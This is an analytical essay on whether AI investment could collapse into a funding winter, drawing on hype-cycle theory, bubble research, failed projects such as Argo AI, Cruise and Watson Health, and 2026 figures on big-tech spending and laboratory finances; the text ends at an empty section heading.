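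In contrast, a 2020 study by Kaivo-oja, cited in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truong, 2025), reportedly found that most of 151 emerging technologies went through all five stages. Truong does not explain how the study identified the stages. If it used Gartner's own placements, a technology could appear to follow the curve because analysts moved it one step to the right each year. The Economist and Mullany also relied on Gartner's placements, but they found that most technologies did not follow the curve despite this bias in its favor.

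For AI, the figures apply to single approaches rather than the whole field. An average technology in the trough has perhaps a 40% chance of recovering. Large language models would probably do better, because they already have far more users than most technologies on a Gartner chart ever get. An AI winter depends on whether money that left one approach would go to another approach within AI or leave the field, which the figures don't measure.

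### Hindsight and vague measures

Mullany attributes the chart's popularity to selective memory. People recall technologies that were hyped early and eventually succeeded, and forget the ones that failed or never had much hype. The Economist lists cloud computing, solar power and social media as technologies that spread without a general bust, while Web3 (a plan to rebuild the internet on the technology behind cryptocurrencies) and 3D printers for the home lost their appeal and have not regained it. Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared on Gartner's chart in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment, with no earlier peak.

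Histories of AI have a similar problem. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected 16 diagrams of AI's summers and winters and rescaled each to run from −10 at its lowest point to +10 at its highest. As a result, a mild dip in one diagram can look as deep as a disaster in another. The diagrams generally show 1995 to 2010 as a winter. None includes the Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages readable by programs, although research on it boomed after 2000.

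Pitkäranta and Hyvönen suggest that AI's history consists of many overlapping hype cycles, and that some ideas, such as software agents, have gone through the cycle more than once. This is plausible as history, but it makes the theory almost impossible to refute. A comeback can count as the slope of enlightenment or as the trigger of a new cycle, and twenty years of unpopularity can count as a long trough. Some scholars call the hype cycle a folk theory, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

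A second difficulty is that "expectations" can mean news coverage, web searches, the mood of social media posts, research papers or investment, which often move in different directions. *Paper Espresso* (2026) sorts AI research topics into Gartner's phases by their share of published papers. It places LLM agents (language models that carry out tasks by themselves) at the peak and language models in general in the trough. The number of papers about language models is still growing, so interest would appear to be rising if it were measured by count instead of share. For example, if papers on a topic go from 400 out of 1,000 to 450 out of 1,500, the count rises by an eighth while the share drops from 40% to 30%.

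In the same data, the median topic took eight months to reach its peak and one month to lose half its share. The fast decline is probably partly noise, because the calculation includes topics with as few as 15 papers. When a small topic peaks in one unusually busy month, the next month will usually be much quieter.

Maturity is no easier to define. Gartner's 1995 chart put speech recognition near the end of the cycle. Mullany, quoted in *Technology adoption swerve* (2017), considers this wrong by two decades, because programs matched human listeners only around 2015, if then. But companies such as Dragon Systems were already selling dictation software in the 1990s. Gartner was far too early if maturity means human-level accuracy, but closer if it means that people will pay for the product.

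### Conditions that make a bubble likely

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch ask the narrower question of when a new technology sets off a speculative bubble in share prices. They studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, including many that had no bubble. Studying only the bubbles, they write, would be like examining the diets of champion racehorses without checking what the losers ate. They could find no earlier study that had systematically compared innovations with and without bubbles.

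They identify four conditions that together make a bubble more likely, and the dot-com boom of the late 1990s met all of them:

- Uncertainty about how companies will make money from the technology. In February 2000 investors valued a Yahoo customer at three times an Amazon customer, and this was largely guesswork.
- A story that persuades investors and founders to make the same bet. The dot-com version was "get big fast", which meant taking losses to attract visitors and expecting profits to follow.
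- Novice investors. Venture investors with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% by 2000.
- "Pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the new technology. The online toy shop eToys was worth $7.7 billion in February 2000, after a year with $30 million in revenue, and shut down in March 2001.

Even a revolutionary invention may not produce a bubble when a condition is missing. In 1879 shares in the main telephone company went from $50 to $600 within months, but ordinary people could hardly buy them. Twelve investors owned over half of the stock, and the average holding among the rest cost about three times a worker's annual pay. Goldfarb and Kirsch can't say whether this was a bubble. In a passage excerpted in *Heuristics for assessing how much of a bubble AI is in*, the journalist Brian Merchant notes that lasers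 and FM radio became major businesses without a bubble, while airplanes, transistors and broadcast radio had bubbles. He adds that Goldfarb and Kirsch score each case from 0 to 8.

The theory is partly circular. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a rise and fall in prices a "bubble" only if many novices took part and there was an identifiable story, so every bubble has both by definition. A stricter test would be whether the four conditions predict any large boom and bust, whoever took part. Some economists also argue that very high prices can be rational when a few startups might become giants, because shareholders can't lose more than they paid.

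Still, this account is more useful than the hype cycle for anyone worried about AI, because an observer can check during a boom whether novices are investing and whether pure-play shares are available to buy. People usually agree on where the hype peaked only after the peak has passed. The conditions help estimate how likely a bubble is to form, but not when it will crash, and they are little help in predicting what happens to the technology afterward.

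### Crashes that did not end use

Railways and the internet are the standard examples of technologies that outlived a crash. In the mid-19th century, British investors poured money into railway shares. Relative to the economy, the mania was several times larger than the dot-com bubble, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch. Prices collapsed, but the companies used the capital they had already raised to lay track across the country. The Nasdaq, an American share index full of technology companies, fell 77% between March 2000 and September 2002, and after inflation it did not regain its peak until 2018. The Economist counted 135 big dot-com companies that failed. But telecom firms had already invested billions in fiber-optic cable, which today's internet runs on, and the number of people online kept growing throughout.

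Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, argues that such manias may even help an economy. Investors normally spend too little on innovation because much of the benefit goes to other people. A mania makes up some of the shortfall, though the last buyers lose money.

However, people choose these two examples because both technologies succeeded, so the examples have the same hindsight problem as the hype cycle. They also concern the use of a technology, whereas an AI winter concerns funding and research. Trains and websites remained worth running after their investors had lost money. Expert systems fared worse after 1987 because many owners found them too expensive to maintain. The comparison therefore depends on whether AI products are worth their running costs once investors stop subsidizing them.

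### Where Gartner puts AI

In 2025 John Lovelock of Gartner said that many bosses were sliding into the trough of disillusionment over generative AI, according to The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment*. Their companies were making slow progress in building it into their products and operations. The same article reported that ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users, twice as many as in February. Lovelock was giving his opinion of executives' mood, and a chart of ordinary users' interest would have shown it rising.

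In August 2026, Gartner's *The AI Seasons Are Changing. Is Your Strategy?* (2026) offered a different scheme, with four scenarios up to 2036 based on how well AI pays and how people feel about it. Gartner describes the present as an "AI spring" of optimism and unclear returns. It considers an "AI fall" the most probable next step, with high returns that go mostly to a few large providers while public trust declines. It treats an AI winter as possible if "the AI bubble bursts". The seasons can come in any order, unlike the stages of Gartner's hype cycle, which follow a fixed sequence. Gartner describes its winter as a period of slower innovation and public backlash but does not mention a fall in funding, and it gives no numerical probability for any of the four scenarios.

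## What happens when one overpromised AI project or approach loses its funding?

Backers usually withdraw from the overpromised project or approach, while AI as a whole continues to be funded. Self-driving cars, computer vision and office automation have each lost most of their funding since 2020 without causing a collapse in the rest of the field. Self-driving cars have since regained more funding than they lost. But AI investment as a whole has had only one downturn since 2013, and a popular new approach appeared in the middle of it, so the field may partly have been lucky.

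### Argo AI

Self-driving cars come closest to a real test of the worst case Drew McDermott described in 1984, in which AI funding collapses because autonomous vehicles do not work. The promises again came with dates, and *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists several predictions for 2020, none of which came true. Business Insider expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by then, and in 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million within a year.

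In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for 2021, according to Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (roughly, "We studied 914 AI companies and came to see bubbles differently"), a 2026 study of AI bubbles by the Chinese outlet Beating. In 2017 Ford committed $1 billion to Argo AI, a startup working on Level 4 cars, which drive without a human ready to take over, but only in certain places or conditions. Volkswagen joined in 2020, and the two carmakers then held equal stakes that together made up most of Argo.

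Ford missed that date and gave up on the car in October 2022. In Ford's *F Q3 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), management cited an estimate that more than $100 billion had gone into Level 4 driving, yet "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale". Argo had also failed to attract new investors, according to AutoInformed, a car-industry news site.

Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo AI, which pushed it to a net loss of $827 million for the quarter (Lienert and White, 2022, *Ford reports net loss on decision to shift spending from Argo AI*, Reuters). The write-off was an accounting entry that involved no cash payment. It was also much larger than Ford's original commitment, either because Ford had invested more since or because Argo's value on its books had risen. Announced losses are therefore a poor guide to how much money an approach has used.

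Ford stayed in AI and automated driving, but moved its spending to in-house driver-assistance systems, which require a human either to supervise the car or to take over when asked. In 2023 it set up a subsidiary for this work, Latitude AI, and staffed it largely with former Argo employees.

### Cruise

General Motors instead increased its investment in Cruise, its self-driving unit, in 2022. GM had bought the three-year-old startup in 2016, according to Good Morning America's *GM scraps Cruise's robotaxi service*. In 2017 GM promised driverless taxis in several cities by 2019, but Cruise did not start charging passengers until June 2022, and then only in San Francisco. By that time Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, had predicted that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, according to Traffic Technology Today's *GM pulls the plug on Cruise robotaxi project*. After missing its 2019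 target, GM had made a bigger promise, much as Hans Moravec remembered AI laboratories doing with DARPA in the 1970s.

In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, GM's robotaxi subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged the person along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, expecting to save more than $1 billion a year, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*. GM merged Cruise's engineers with its own to work on driver assistance for private cars.

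Accounts of the total cost differ. Traffic Technology Today says that GM invested more than $10 billion. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* gives a figure of $2.4 billion, citing securities filings, but also reports operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016 and revenue of less than $500 million. Cruise's backers almost certainly spent more than $2.4 billion to cover those losses, and GM, as the majority owner, probably paid most of the difference.

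Ford and GM ended up with similar plans but gave different reasons for quitting. Ford's management doubted that anyone could make money from Level 4 cars. WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* reports that two years later GM cited the time and money Cruise still needed, and also "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". Citing competition suggests that GM didn't consider the market hopeless. By 2024 the approach was recovering, and GM had fallen behind.

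### The return of money to Waymo

Beating's figures, published on Huxiu, show that annual funding for self-driving companies fell 85% in 2025 dollars, from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023. In the first 11 months of 2026, the companies raised $18.7 billion, more than in all of 2021.

Self-driving funding has recovered overall, but probably not for most companies, because most of the new money went to Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. From 2016 to 2021, 35 self-driving companies in the database raised money, and the largest recipient, Cruise, received 23% of it. From 2024 to 2026, 30 companies raised money, and Waymo received 68%. If Waymo's share was the same in 2026 alone, the other companies together raised about $6 billion that year, roughly half of what all self-driving companies raised in 2021.

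Beating compares the first boom to an expensive audition in which road tests and accident records eliminated most of the companies, and by the second boom investors knew which ones to pick. That is probably part of the explanation, but Waymo also had a very rich parent that kept funding it during the years when Argo could not find a new investor. Survival may therefore have depended as much on investors' patience and money as on technology.

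An approach that loses its backers can take decades to come back. Software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, were fashionable in the 1990s. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote a researcher who warned in a 1996 paper that companies ignoring agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later, the same researcher admitted in a co-written paper that expectations had been too high. Agents became a leading theme of AI again only in the 2020s, built on language models, which did not exist in any useful form when the first backers lost interest.

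### IBM Watson Health

Watson, a question-answering program, beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM soon began selling it to hospitals. Mitchell quotes an IBM executive's boast that Watson could "read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds", and the company's description of it as "a first step into cognitive systems". Mitchell objects that Watson did not read the way a doctor does, and that success at one narrow task need not be a step toward general ability. Neither claim had a date, so there was no particular year in which IBM had to admit failure.

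MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas worked with IBM on a system to advise cancer doctors. A University of Texas audit later put the cost at about $62 million, and the hospital shelved the system without using it in clinical care. Meanwhile, IBM expanded its health business by buying Merge Healthcare, a maker of medical imaging software, for $1 billion in 2015 and Truven Health Analytics, which held data on millions of patients, for $2.6 billion in 2016.

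In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. The companies did not disclose the price, but press reports put it at more than $1 billion. If it was close to that, IBM got back less than a third of what it had paid for Merge and Truven alone. Francisco Partners bought mostly data and conventional software, which hospitals and insurers could use whether or not Watson worked.

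Watson's troubles did not put investors off medical AI. In Beating's data, funding for medical AI peaked in 2021, several years after the MD Anderson project had failed. It then fell 75% over two years, but IBM's experience was already well known by then, and rising interest rates were hurting most technology startups. IBM also kept using the Watson name. In June 2025, according to Stanford HAI, it bought a startup called Seek AI to launch a laboratory named Watsonx AI Labs. The winter of the late 1980s did much more damage to the field's reputation. When Mitchell finished a PhD in 1990, Mitchell was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off job applications.

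### Character.AI

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, has more than one plausible cause. In August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and hire back its co-founder Noam Shazeer, which McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, calls an unusual way to "acquire" a company. According to Huxiu, existing investors usually receive the fee from such a deal first, and the remaining staff and later investors bear more of the risk. By 2025 Character.AI was considering a sale or new funding, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

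Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Families had sued it, claiming that their teenage children had harmed or killed themselves after using its chatbots, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million, partly in cash, for the company's platform and AI models. Disney bid $20 million for a non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. A bankruptcy court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8. Together the bids come to about 2% of what Google paid two years earlier for a license and to hire the people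 it most wanted.

*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) drew a conclusion about the whole industry from court filings showing that the company was still losing a lot of cash. *Character.ai Bankruptcy Is First AI Bubble Domino to Fall* (2026) appeared a day later. Both conclude too much from one company. The lawsuits and the loss of its founders could have bankrupted Character.AI even if its chatbots had been cheap to run. The losses are some evidence that consumer chatbots struggle to cover their costs, but investors evidently did not apply that lesson to every AI company, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than six weeks after the filing.

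### How often dated promises come true

Individual cases like these are easy to pick selectively, so Beating's larger database is useful. As described on Huxiu, it covers 914 companies, 1,742 financings and valuations, and 239 public promises or predictions about AI that named a target year. The oldest, from 1958, was that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

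By Beating's count, 13 promises came true on time, 5 came true late, 17 came true in part, and 89 have not come true. About 10% of these 124 promises came true on time. The other 115 of the 239 promises in the article are presumably not due yet. A summary at the top of the article applies the 10% to all 239, but 13 out of 239 is about 5%.

Musk made 78 of the 239 promises, mainly about self-driving cars, robotaxis and Tesla's Optimus robots, and kept 5 of them on time. Beating does not say how many of the 78 are among the 124 promises with a result. If all 78 are, everyone else kept 8 of 46 promises on time, or 17%. If only half are, everyone else kept 8 of 85, or 9%. Musk therefore has a large influence on the sample, but the rate is low with or without him. It is lower still for self-driving, where 6 of 95 promises have come true, though many of those 95 must be Musk's.

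The sample probably exaggerates how unreliable the industry is, because journalists report bold promises by famous people, while a modest product plan completed on schedule may never get into a database like this. Beating also suggests that something promised in three years will typically take ten or more. This rule is based only on the promises that were missed, and excludes the 13 that were kept on time. For the promises still unmet, the median time elapsed so far is 3.7 times the promised period, and the five that were kept late took between 1.8 and 3.7 times as long as promised.

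Beating also argues that optimistic timetables bring in funding before the technology is ready, and that much of the research would never have found a backer without them. This is plausible for self-driving vehicles, where an honest forecast in 2016 would have meant telling investors to wait a decade or more.

### Does the money move to other approaches?

Beating added up the financings by approach and year, in 2025 dollars. Funding fell by more than half in 14 of the 84 cases, or one in six, where it could compare an approach's funding with the year before. Enterprise AI, which here includes software that automates routine office work, raised $5.1 billion in 2021 and then averaged less than $0.7 billion a year over the next two years, a drop of 86%. Computer vision funding fell 67% in the two years after its 2020 peak.

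Private investment in AI as a whole never halved in any year after 2013. The largest annual fall was 22%, in 2022. Beating's totals come from Stanford HAI and match the original. Beating concludes that when investors abandon an approach, they rarely take their money out of AI.

The figures support this less strongly than they seem to. A total is nearly always steadier than its parts, even when no money moves between them. Suppose two approaches raise $10 billion each, and the next year one raises $4 billion while the other still raises $10 billion. Funding for the first has fallen 60% and total funding only 30%, though no investor has moved money from one approach to the other.

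Better evidence that funding moved comes from companies building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In Beating's data, these companies raised about $1.1 billion in 2022 and $18 billion in 2023, while self-driving funding was at its low point. The increase was larger than self-driving's entire decline since 2021. The money did not necessarily come from the same investors. Ford and GM, for instance, moved theirs into driver assistance. New backers probably arrived as old ones left, which protects the field equally well if new ones keep arriving.

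Some founders moved from one wave of AI companies to the next, at least in China. According to Huxiu, 29% of the founders of Chinese robotics companies in the database came from companies of the previous wave, mostly self-driving firms. So did 22% of the founders of Chinese language-model companies, mostly from computer vision. Only 8.5% of the founders of American frontier laboratories came from the previous wave, while most came from other frontier laboratories or big technology companies.

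The database has other limits. A media outlet compiled it by searching industry rankings, stock-exchange lists and records of defunct startups for companies that mattered in each wave. Stanford HAI counted 5,505 private AI investments in 2025 alone, about three times as many as Beating has for all years. With so few deals, one giant round can double an approach's funding, and its absence a year later can halve it, so some of the 14 sharp falls were probably only noise. The categories are also Beating's own, and if a computer-vision company starts calling itself a language-model company, money can seem to move between approaches when only the label has changed.

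Beating goes further and says that capital has not left AI as a whole since the late 1980s. But its yearly totals start in 2013, so they can't show whether capital left in the 1990s or 2000s. The totals include only one downturn, in 2022 and 2023, which is very little evidence for a general rule.

### When one failure discredits everything called AI

One AI project's failure is more likely to damage others when people blame the method than when they blame the task. Expert systems had the same weaknesses in a bank as in a factory, so each disappointed customer was a warning to the others. Self-driving cars rely on neural networks, as chatbots do, but hardly anyone took the missed deadlines as proof that neural networks don't work. The usual explanation was that driving is unusually hard and mistakes on the road can kill. An error rate of one in twenty would make a self-driving car useless,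 but a chatbot with that rate may still be worth paying for.

How much a project's failure hurts AI's reputation also depends on how the project was labeled. The founders of the Semantic Web, which faded after its research boom in the 2000s, had imagined intelligent agents acting for web users. But Pitkäranta and Hyvönen point out that computer science's standard classification lists it under information systems instead of artificial intelligence. Few people thought of it as AI, so its decline did the field's reputation little harm. IBM, by contrast, advertised Watson as the start of a new era of computing. A company that sells one product as a step toward machine intelligence in general invites people to judge the whole idea by that product.

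Containing the damage also depends on investors having something else in AI to fund. ChatGPT appeared about a month after Ford closed Argo. In 1987 there was no comparable successor, because neural networks were still decades from large commercial success. If ChatGPT had come out five years later, the fall in AI investment that began in 2022 might have lasted much longer, and historians might now describe self-driving cars as the failure that ended the boom.

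Funders can also withdraw from several approaches at once for reasons unrelated to any of them. Beating attributes the 2022 downturn to higher interest rates and falling technology shares, so it would be a mistake to count every approach that shrank that year as a separate broken promise.

The effect on the rest of AI probably depends most on the size of the failing approach. Self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021, about 8% of the private AI investment that Stanford HAI recorded for that year, so the field would have survived even if they had all disappeared. The real share was somewhat lower, because the $11.1 billion, which comes from Beating, is in 2025 dollars. Frontier-model companies raised $93.1 billion in 2025, about 27% of that year's total, and many of the other companies that investors now count as AI sell them chips or build products on their models.

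## How could today's concentrated AI investment collapse?

A collapse would most likely begin with AI companies earning less than their backers expected. It would become a winter only if the largest technology companies then cut their own spending. Four of them probably spend more on AI than all venture funds and other private investors combined. They can keep building through a stock market crash, but they are borrowing more to do it, and some of their biggest customers are AI labs that depend on investors. AI shares fell sharply in October and November 2026, but spending has not clearly fallen so far.

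### Who pays for the boom

For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital expenditure, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together that is as much as $740 billion. The 2025 total was about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Some of this spending has little to do with AI, since Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses. Beating reports on Huxiu that the four companies' capital expenditure equals 2.44% of US GDP, and that investment in information equipment and software has reached 5.37% of GDP, above its dot-com peak.

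By late October 2026 the four companies and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes energy, equipment, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. In a downturn such commitments would slow the fall in spending, because a company that has signed a long lease must keep paying even if AI disappoints. They would also leave less money for anything the company had not yet signed for.

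Alphabet, Meta and Amazon used to be able to pay for data centers out of their profits. But third-quarter results showed that AI spending had turned their cash flow negative, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026; roughly, "Nasdaq 100 nears a bear market as $8.5 trillion goes up in smoke"). They now have to cover the gap from savings, loans or sales of new shares.

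It is hard to say how much of the boom is funded by debt. According to an estimate by Beating, AI-related bond issues exceed $680 billion, about nine-tenths of the four companies' planned capital expenditure. But many other companies also issue such bonds, so debt must fund a smaller share of the four companies' spending than that. *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) puts data-center debt at barely $250 billion a year. Zitron is a committed critic of the industry with no obvious reason to choose a low number, so the two estimates probably count different things.

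Alphabet also raised $85 billion in June by selling shares. Zitron cites the economist Paul Kedrosky's view that such sales suggest debt is becoming harder to get. That may be right, but companies also like to sell shares when the price is high, and Alphabet sold months before share prices fell in the autumn.

The two largest independent laboratories have very different finances. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion, and its operating loss was $567 million, about 3% of revenue, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs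 jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The article also reports a net loss of $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

(Comparing the two revenues flatters Anthropic, which counts sales through partners in full. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) traces a widely repeated figure of $70 billion a year for OpenAI to an adjustment that did the same.)

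Anthropic's weak point is its spending commitments. Its filing disclosed about $895 billion of them, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. In June, Zitron could find only $375 billion, so either the total more than doubled within months or press reports had missed a lot of it. Whether Anthropic can afford these commitments depends almost entirely on its quarterly revenue growth, which slowed from about 144% to about 47%. Revenue would more than quadruple in a year if it kept growing 47% a quarter, but would rise by less than half at 10% a quarter.

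AI companies received 82.7% of US venture capital in 2026, according to Beating's figures on Huxiu, up from 35.3% in 2021, when cryptocurrencies, financial technology and business software were also booming. AI's share can't rise much further, so further growth in AI investment has to come from larger venture funds or other investors. Beating says sovereign wealth funds, cloud companies and chipmakers started making investments of tens of billions of dollars in 2025.

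AI companies also raise money more often than they used to. The median gap between funding rounds has fallen from 15 months in 2021 to seven. If investors stopped funding them, many startups would presumably run short of money within a year, though some raise it long before they need it.

### Why concentration matters

The change in total funding is a weighted sum of the changes in its parts:

total change = w₁ × c₁ + w₂ × c₂ + …

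Here w is an approach's share of the funding at the start, and c is the percentage by which its funding changes. If an approach with 10% of the funding loses 60% of that funding and nothing else changes, the total falls by 6%. If the approach starts with 60% of the funding, the same percentage loss lowers the total by 36%.

Self-driving cars were close to the smaller case. They had about 8% of private AI investment in 2021 and lost 85% of their funding in two years, which by itself would have lowered the total by about 7%. Generative AI had 49.6% in 2025, so a loss of 60% there would take away 30%. That would be the worst fall in the series, though it still wouldn't halve the total, as the definition of a winter used here requires. One approach can do that alone only if it holds at least half of the money:

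| Share of funding held by the approach | Loss that would halve the total, if nothing else changes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 90% | 56% |

The assumption that nothing else changes is a strong one, and the actual fall could be smaller or larger. Suppose again that an approach with 60% of the funds loses 60%. If investors put a third of the withdrawn money into other kinds of AI, the total falls by 24% instead of 36%. If they panic and also cut funding for everything else by 35%, the total halves. After 2021, investors could move their money to other kinds of AI. It is less clear where they would move it if they left language models, since many of the other fashionable approaches, such as agents, are built on them.

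A winter by this definition almost has to involve Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, because the definition adds capital expenditure to private investment. Frontier-model companies raised $294.2 billion in the first 11 months of 2026, according to Beating, compared with the four companies' $740 billion of capital expenditure. If all of that funding vanished while the four kept spending, the combined sum would fall by 28%. If the four halved their spending and investors carried on, it would fall by 36%. Neither drop would be enough to meet the definition, but halving both amounts would be. This rough calculation leaves out thousands of smaller AI companies and counts some dollars twice, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

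The companies making most of today's AI investment could do a lot of damage without abandoning AI. If they merely went back to what they spent in 2025, their capital expenditure would fall by 45%.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the money in AI comes from companies that expect to get it back as sales. By June 2026, Anthropic had promised to buy $330 billion of computing and chips from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, by Zitron's count. Google and Amazon had also invested in Anthropic that spring, and Google planned to put in up to $40 billion. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, has invested in other companies in the industry and given financial guarantees. According to 凤凰网, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, investors began asking how new management would handle these arrangements.

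In such a deal, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in a startup that rents out computing power, and the startup might spend all of it on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker can then report $10 billion of sales and owns shares it bought for $10 billion, but it has received no outside money and has paid $3 billion for manufacturing. If the startup finds customers, the deal was a good way to start a new business. Otherwise, the chipmaker writes off the shares and loses future chip sales to the startup.

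The chipmaker's loss depends on whether it had other buyers. If it could have sold the same chips for cash, it has lost $10 billion. If the chips would otherwise have gone unsold, it has lost about $3 billion, and the bigger problem is that its sales made demand look stronger than it was.

Guarantees are riskier in one respect. A supplier that guarantees a customer's loan pays nothing as long as business is good. But in a downturn many customers may fail at once, and the supplier then has to pay their lenders while its own sales are falling.

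The boom is only partly circular. Google's $40 billion would cover a small part of what Anthropic has agreed to buy, so most of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers or from investors that don't sell chips. Supplier finance is still dangerous because it ties together companies that look independent, so they could all withdraw at the same time, as companies and the Pentagon did in the late 1980s.

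Suppliers also give investors in struggling startups a way to cash out. Between September 2025 and August 2026, Nvidia paid about $26.9 billion in three deals to license technology from Enfabrica, Groq and Poolside and hire their leading staff, according to Beating's count on Huxiu. If Nvidia's profits shrank, investors could no longer count on deals like these and might become more careful about funding startups.

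### From weak revenue to less money for laboratories

AI investment could collapse if AI companies earn less than expected. Lenders might then charge higher interest or refuse to lend, leading builders to cancel data centers. Chip orders would fall, and AI laboratories would find it harder to raise money. The process could stop at any of these steps.

**Revenue.** OpenAI's annualized revenue (the latest month multiplied by 12) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to press reports cited in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). It had hardly changed in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's internal fourth-quarter target (implying a target of roughly $62 billion). This doesn't mean that demand for AI is weak, because customers may have gone to a competitor. Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania*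 reports that the price of tokens, the small units of text by which laboratories charge for their models, has fallen considerably, which investors took as a more general sign that demand is not unlimited at any price. Lower prices can also bring in more customers. If use grows faster than prices fall, revenue rises and the chain stops there, but that depends on whether the products are worth paying for.

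Lenders and investors have already become stricter with the weakest borrowers. In early October, several companies delayed or withdrew plans to sell shares to the public, including Firmus Grid, an Australian firm that rents out AI chips; AirTrunk, a Singapore data-center operator; and SB Energy, a data-center and power company backed by SoftBank. By late November, the stock market was largely closed to new companies that rent out chips, and even Meta had to pay more to borrow. But Meta could still borrow, and a company with a huge advertising business earns only a bit less when credit tightens, which can ruin a small firm that has only data centers.

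Credit could also tighten for reasons unrelated to AI. On December 4 the US government was paying 5.02% to borrow for ten years, and traders saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates the following week. Higher rates contributed to the downturn of 2022, when the industry had much less debt.

**Data centers.** Some planned data centers are certain to be canceled even if AI does well. Zitron cites plans for 190 gigawatts of data centers and Huang's estimate that each gigawatt costs $80–100 billion. Zitron puts the total at $9.5–15 trillion, but multiplying the two figures gives $15–19 trillion. Either total is far more than anyone has offered to pay, so developers must have announced many projects they will never build. News of a canceled data center is therefore weak evidence of a collapse. It would be more worrying if Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta lowered its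 capital expenditure plans for a whole year.

Political opposition can also stop data center projects. Several candidates who opposed new data centers won in the US midterm elections in early November, according to 凤凰网. Local opposition hurts chipmakers and builders the same way weak demand does. It may help companies that already own data centers, because it limits competition.

Three customers accounted for 54% of Nvidia's revenue, according to a filing that Zitron cites. Zitron thinks they are Taiwanese manufacturers that build servers for Microsoft, Google and Meta. If all three halved their orders, Nvidia's revenue would fall by 27%, or by less if other buyers were waiting for chips. There is some evidence that they are. Paul O'Brien, a trustee of Wyoming's $14 billion public pension fund, told Institutional Investor that even old AI chips are getting more expensive to rent.

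If their own profits fell, Google, Amazon and Nvidia would have less to invest in AI laboratories, and other investors would probably be more cautious too. Anthropic has some protection because it has just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market. OpenAI has less, as its losses are much larger relative to its revenue. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) reports that OpenAI is preparing for a possible listing in 2027, but a bad market could delay it.

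A glut of chips would also help laboratories by making computing cheaper. Anthropic mainly blamed its third-quarter loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, and those costs would fall first in a slump. The cost of its long-term commitments might not fall, depending on how the contracts set the price.

If a laboratory couldn't meet its commitments, the cloud companies that built data centers for it would lose revenue they had counted on. Their lenders would then tighten credit, and the chain would repeat with larger companies in place of the small ones. This is probably the most plausible way for a financing problem at one or two laboratories to reach the big four, whose spending determines whether there is a winter.

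### The sell-off of autumn 2026

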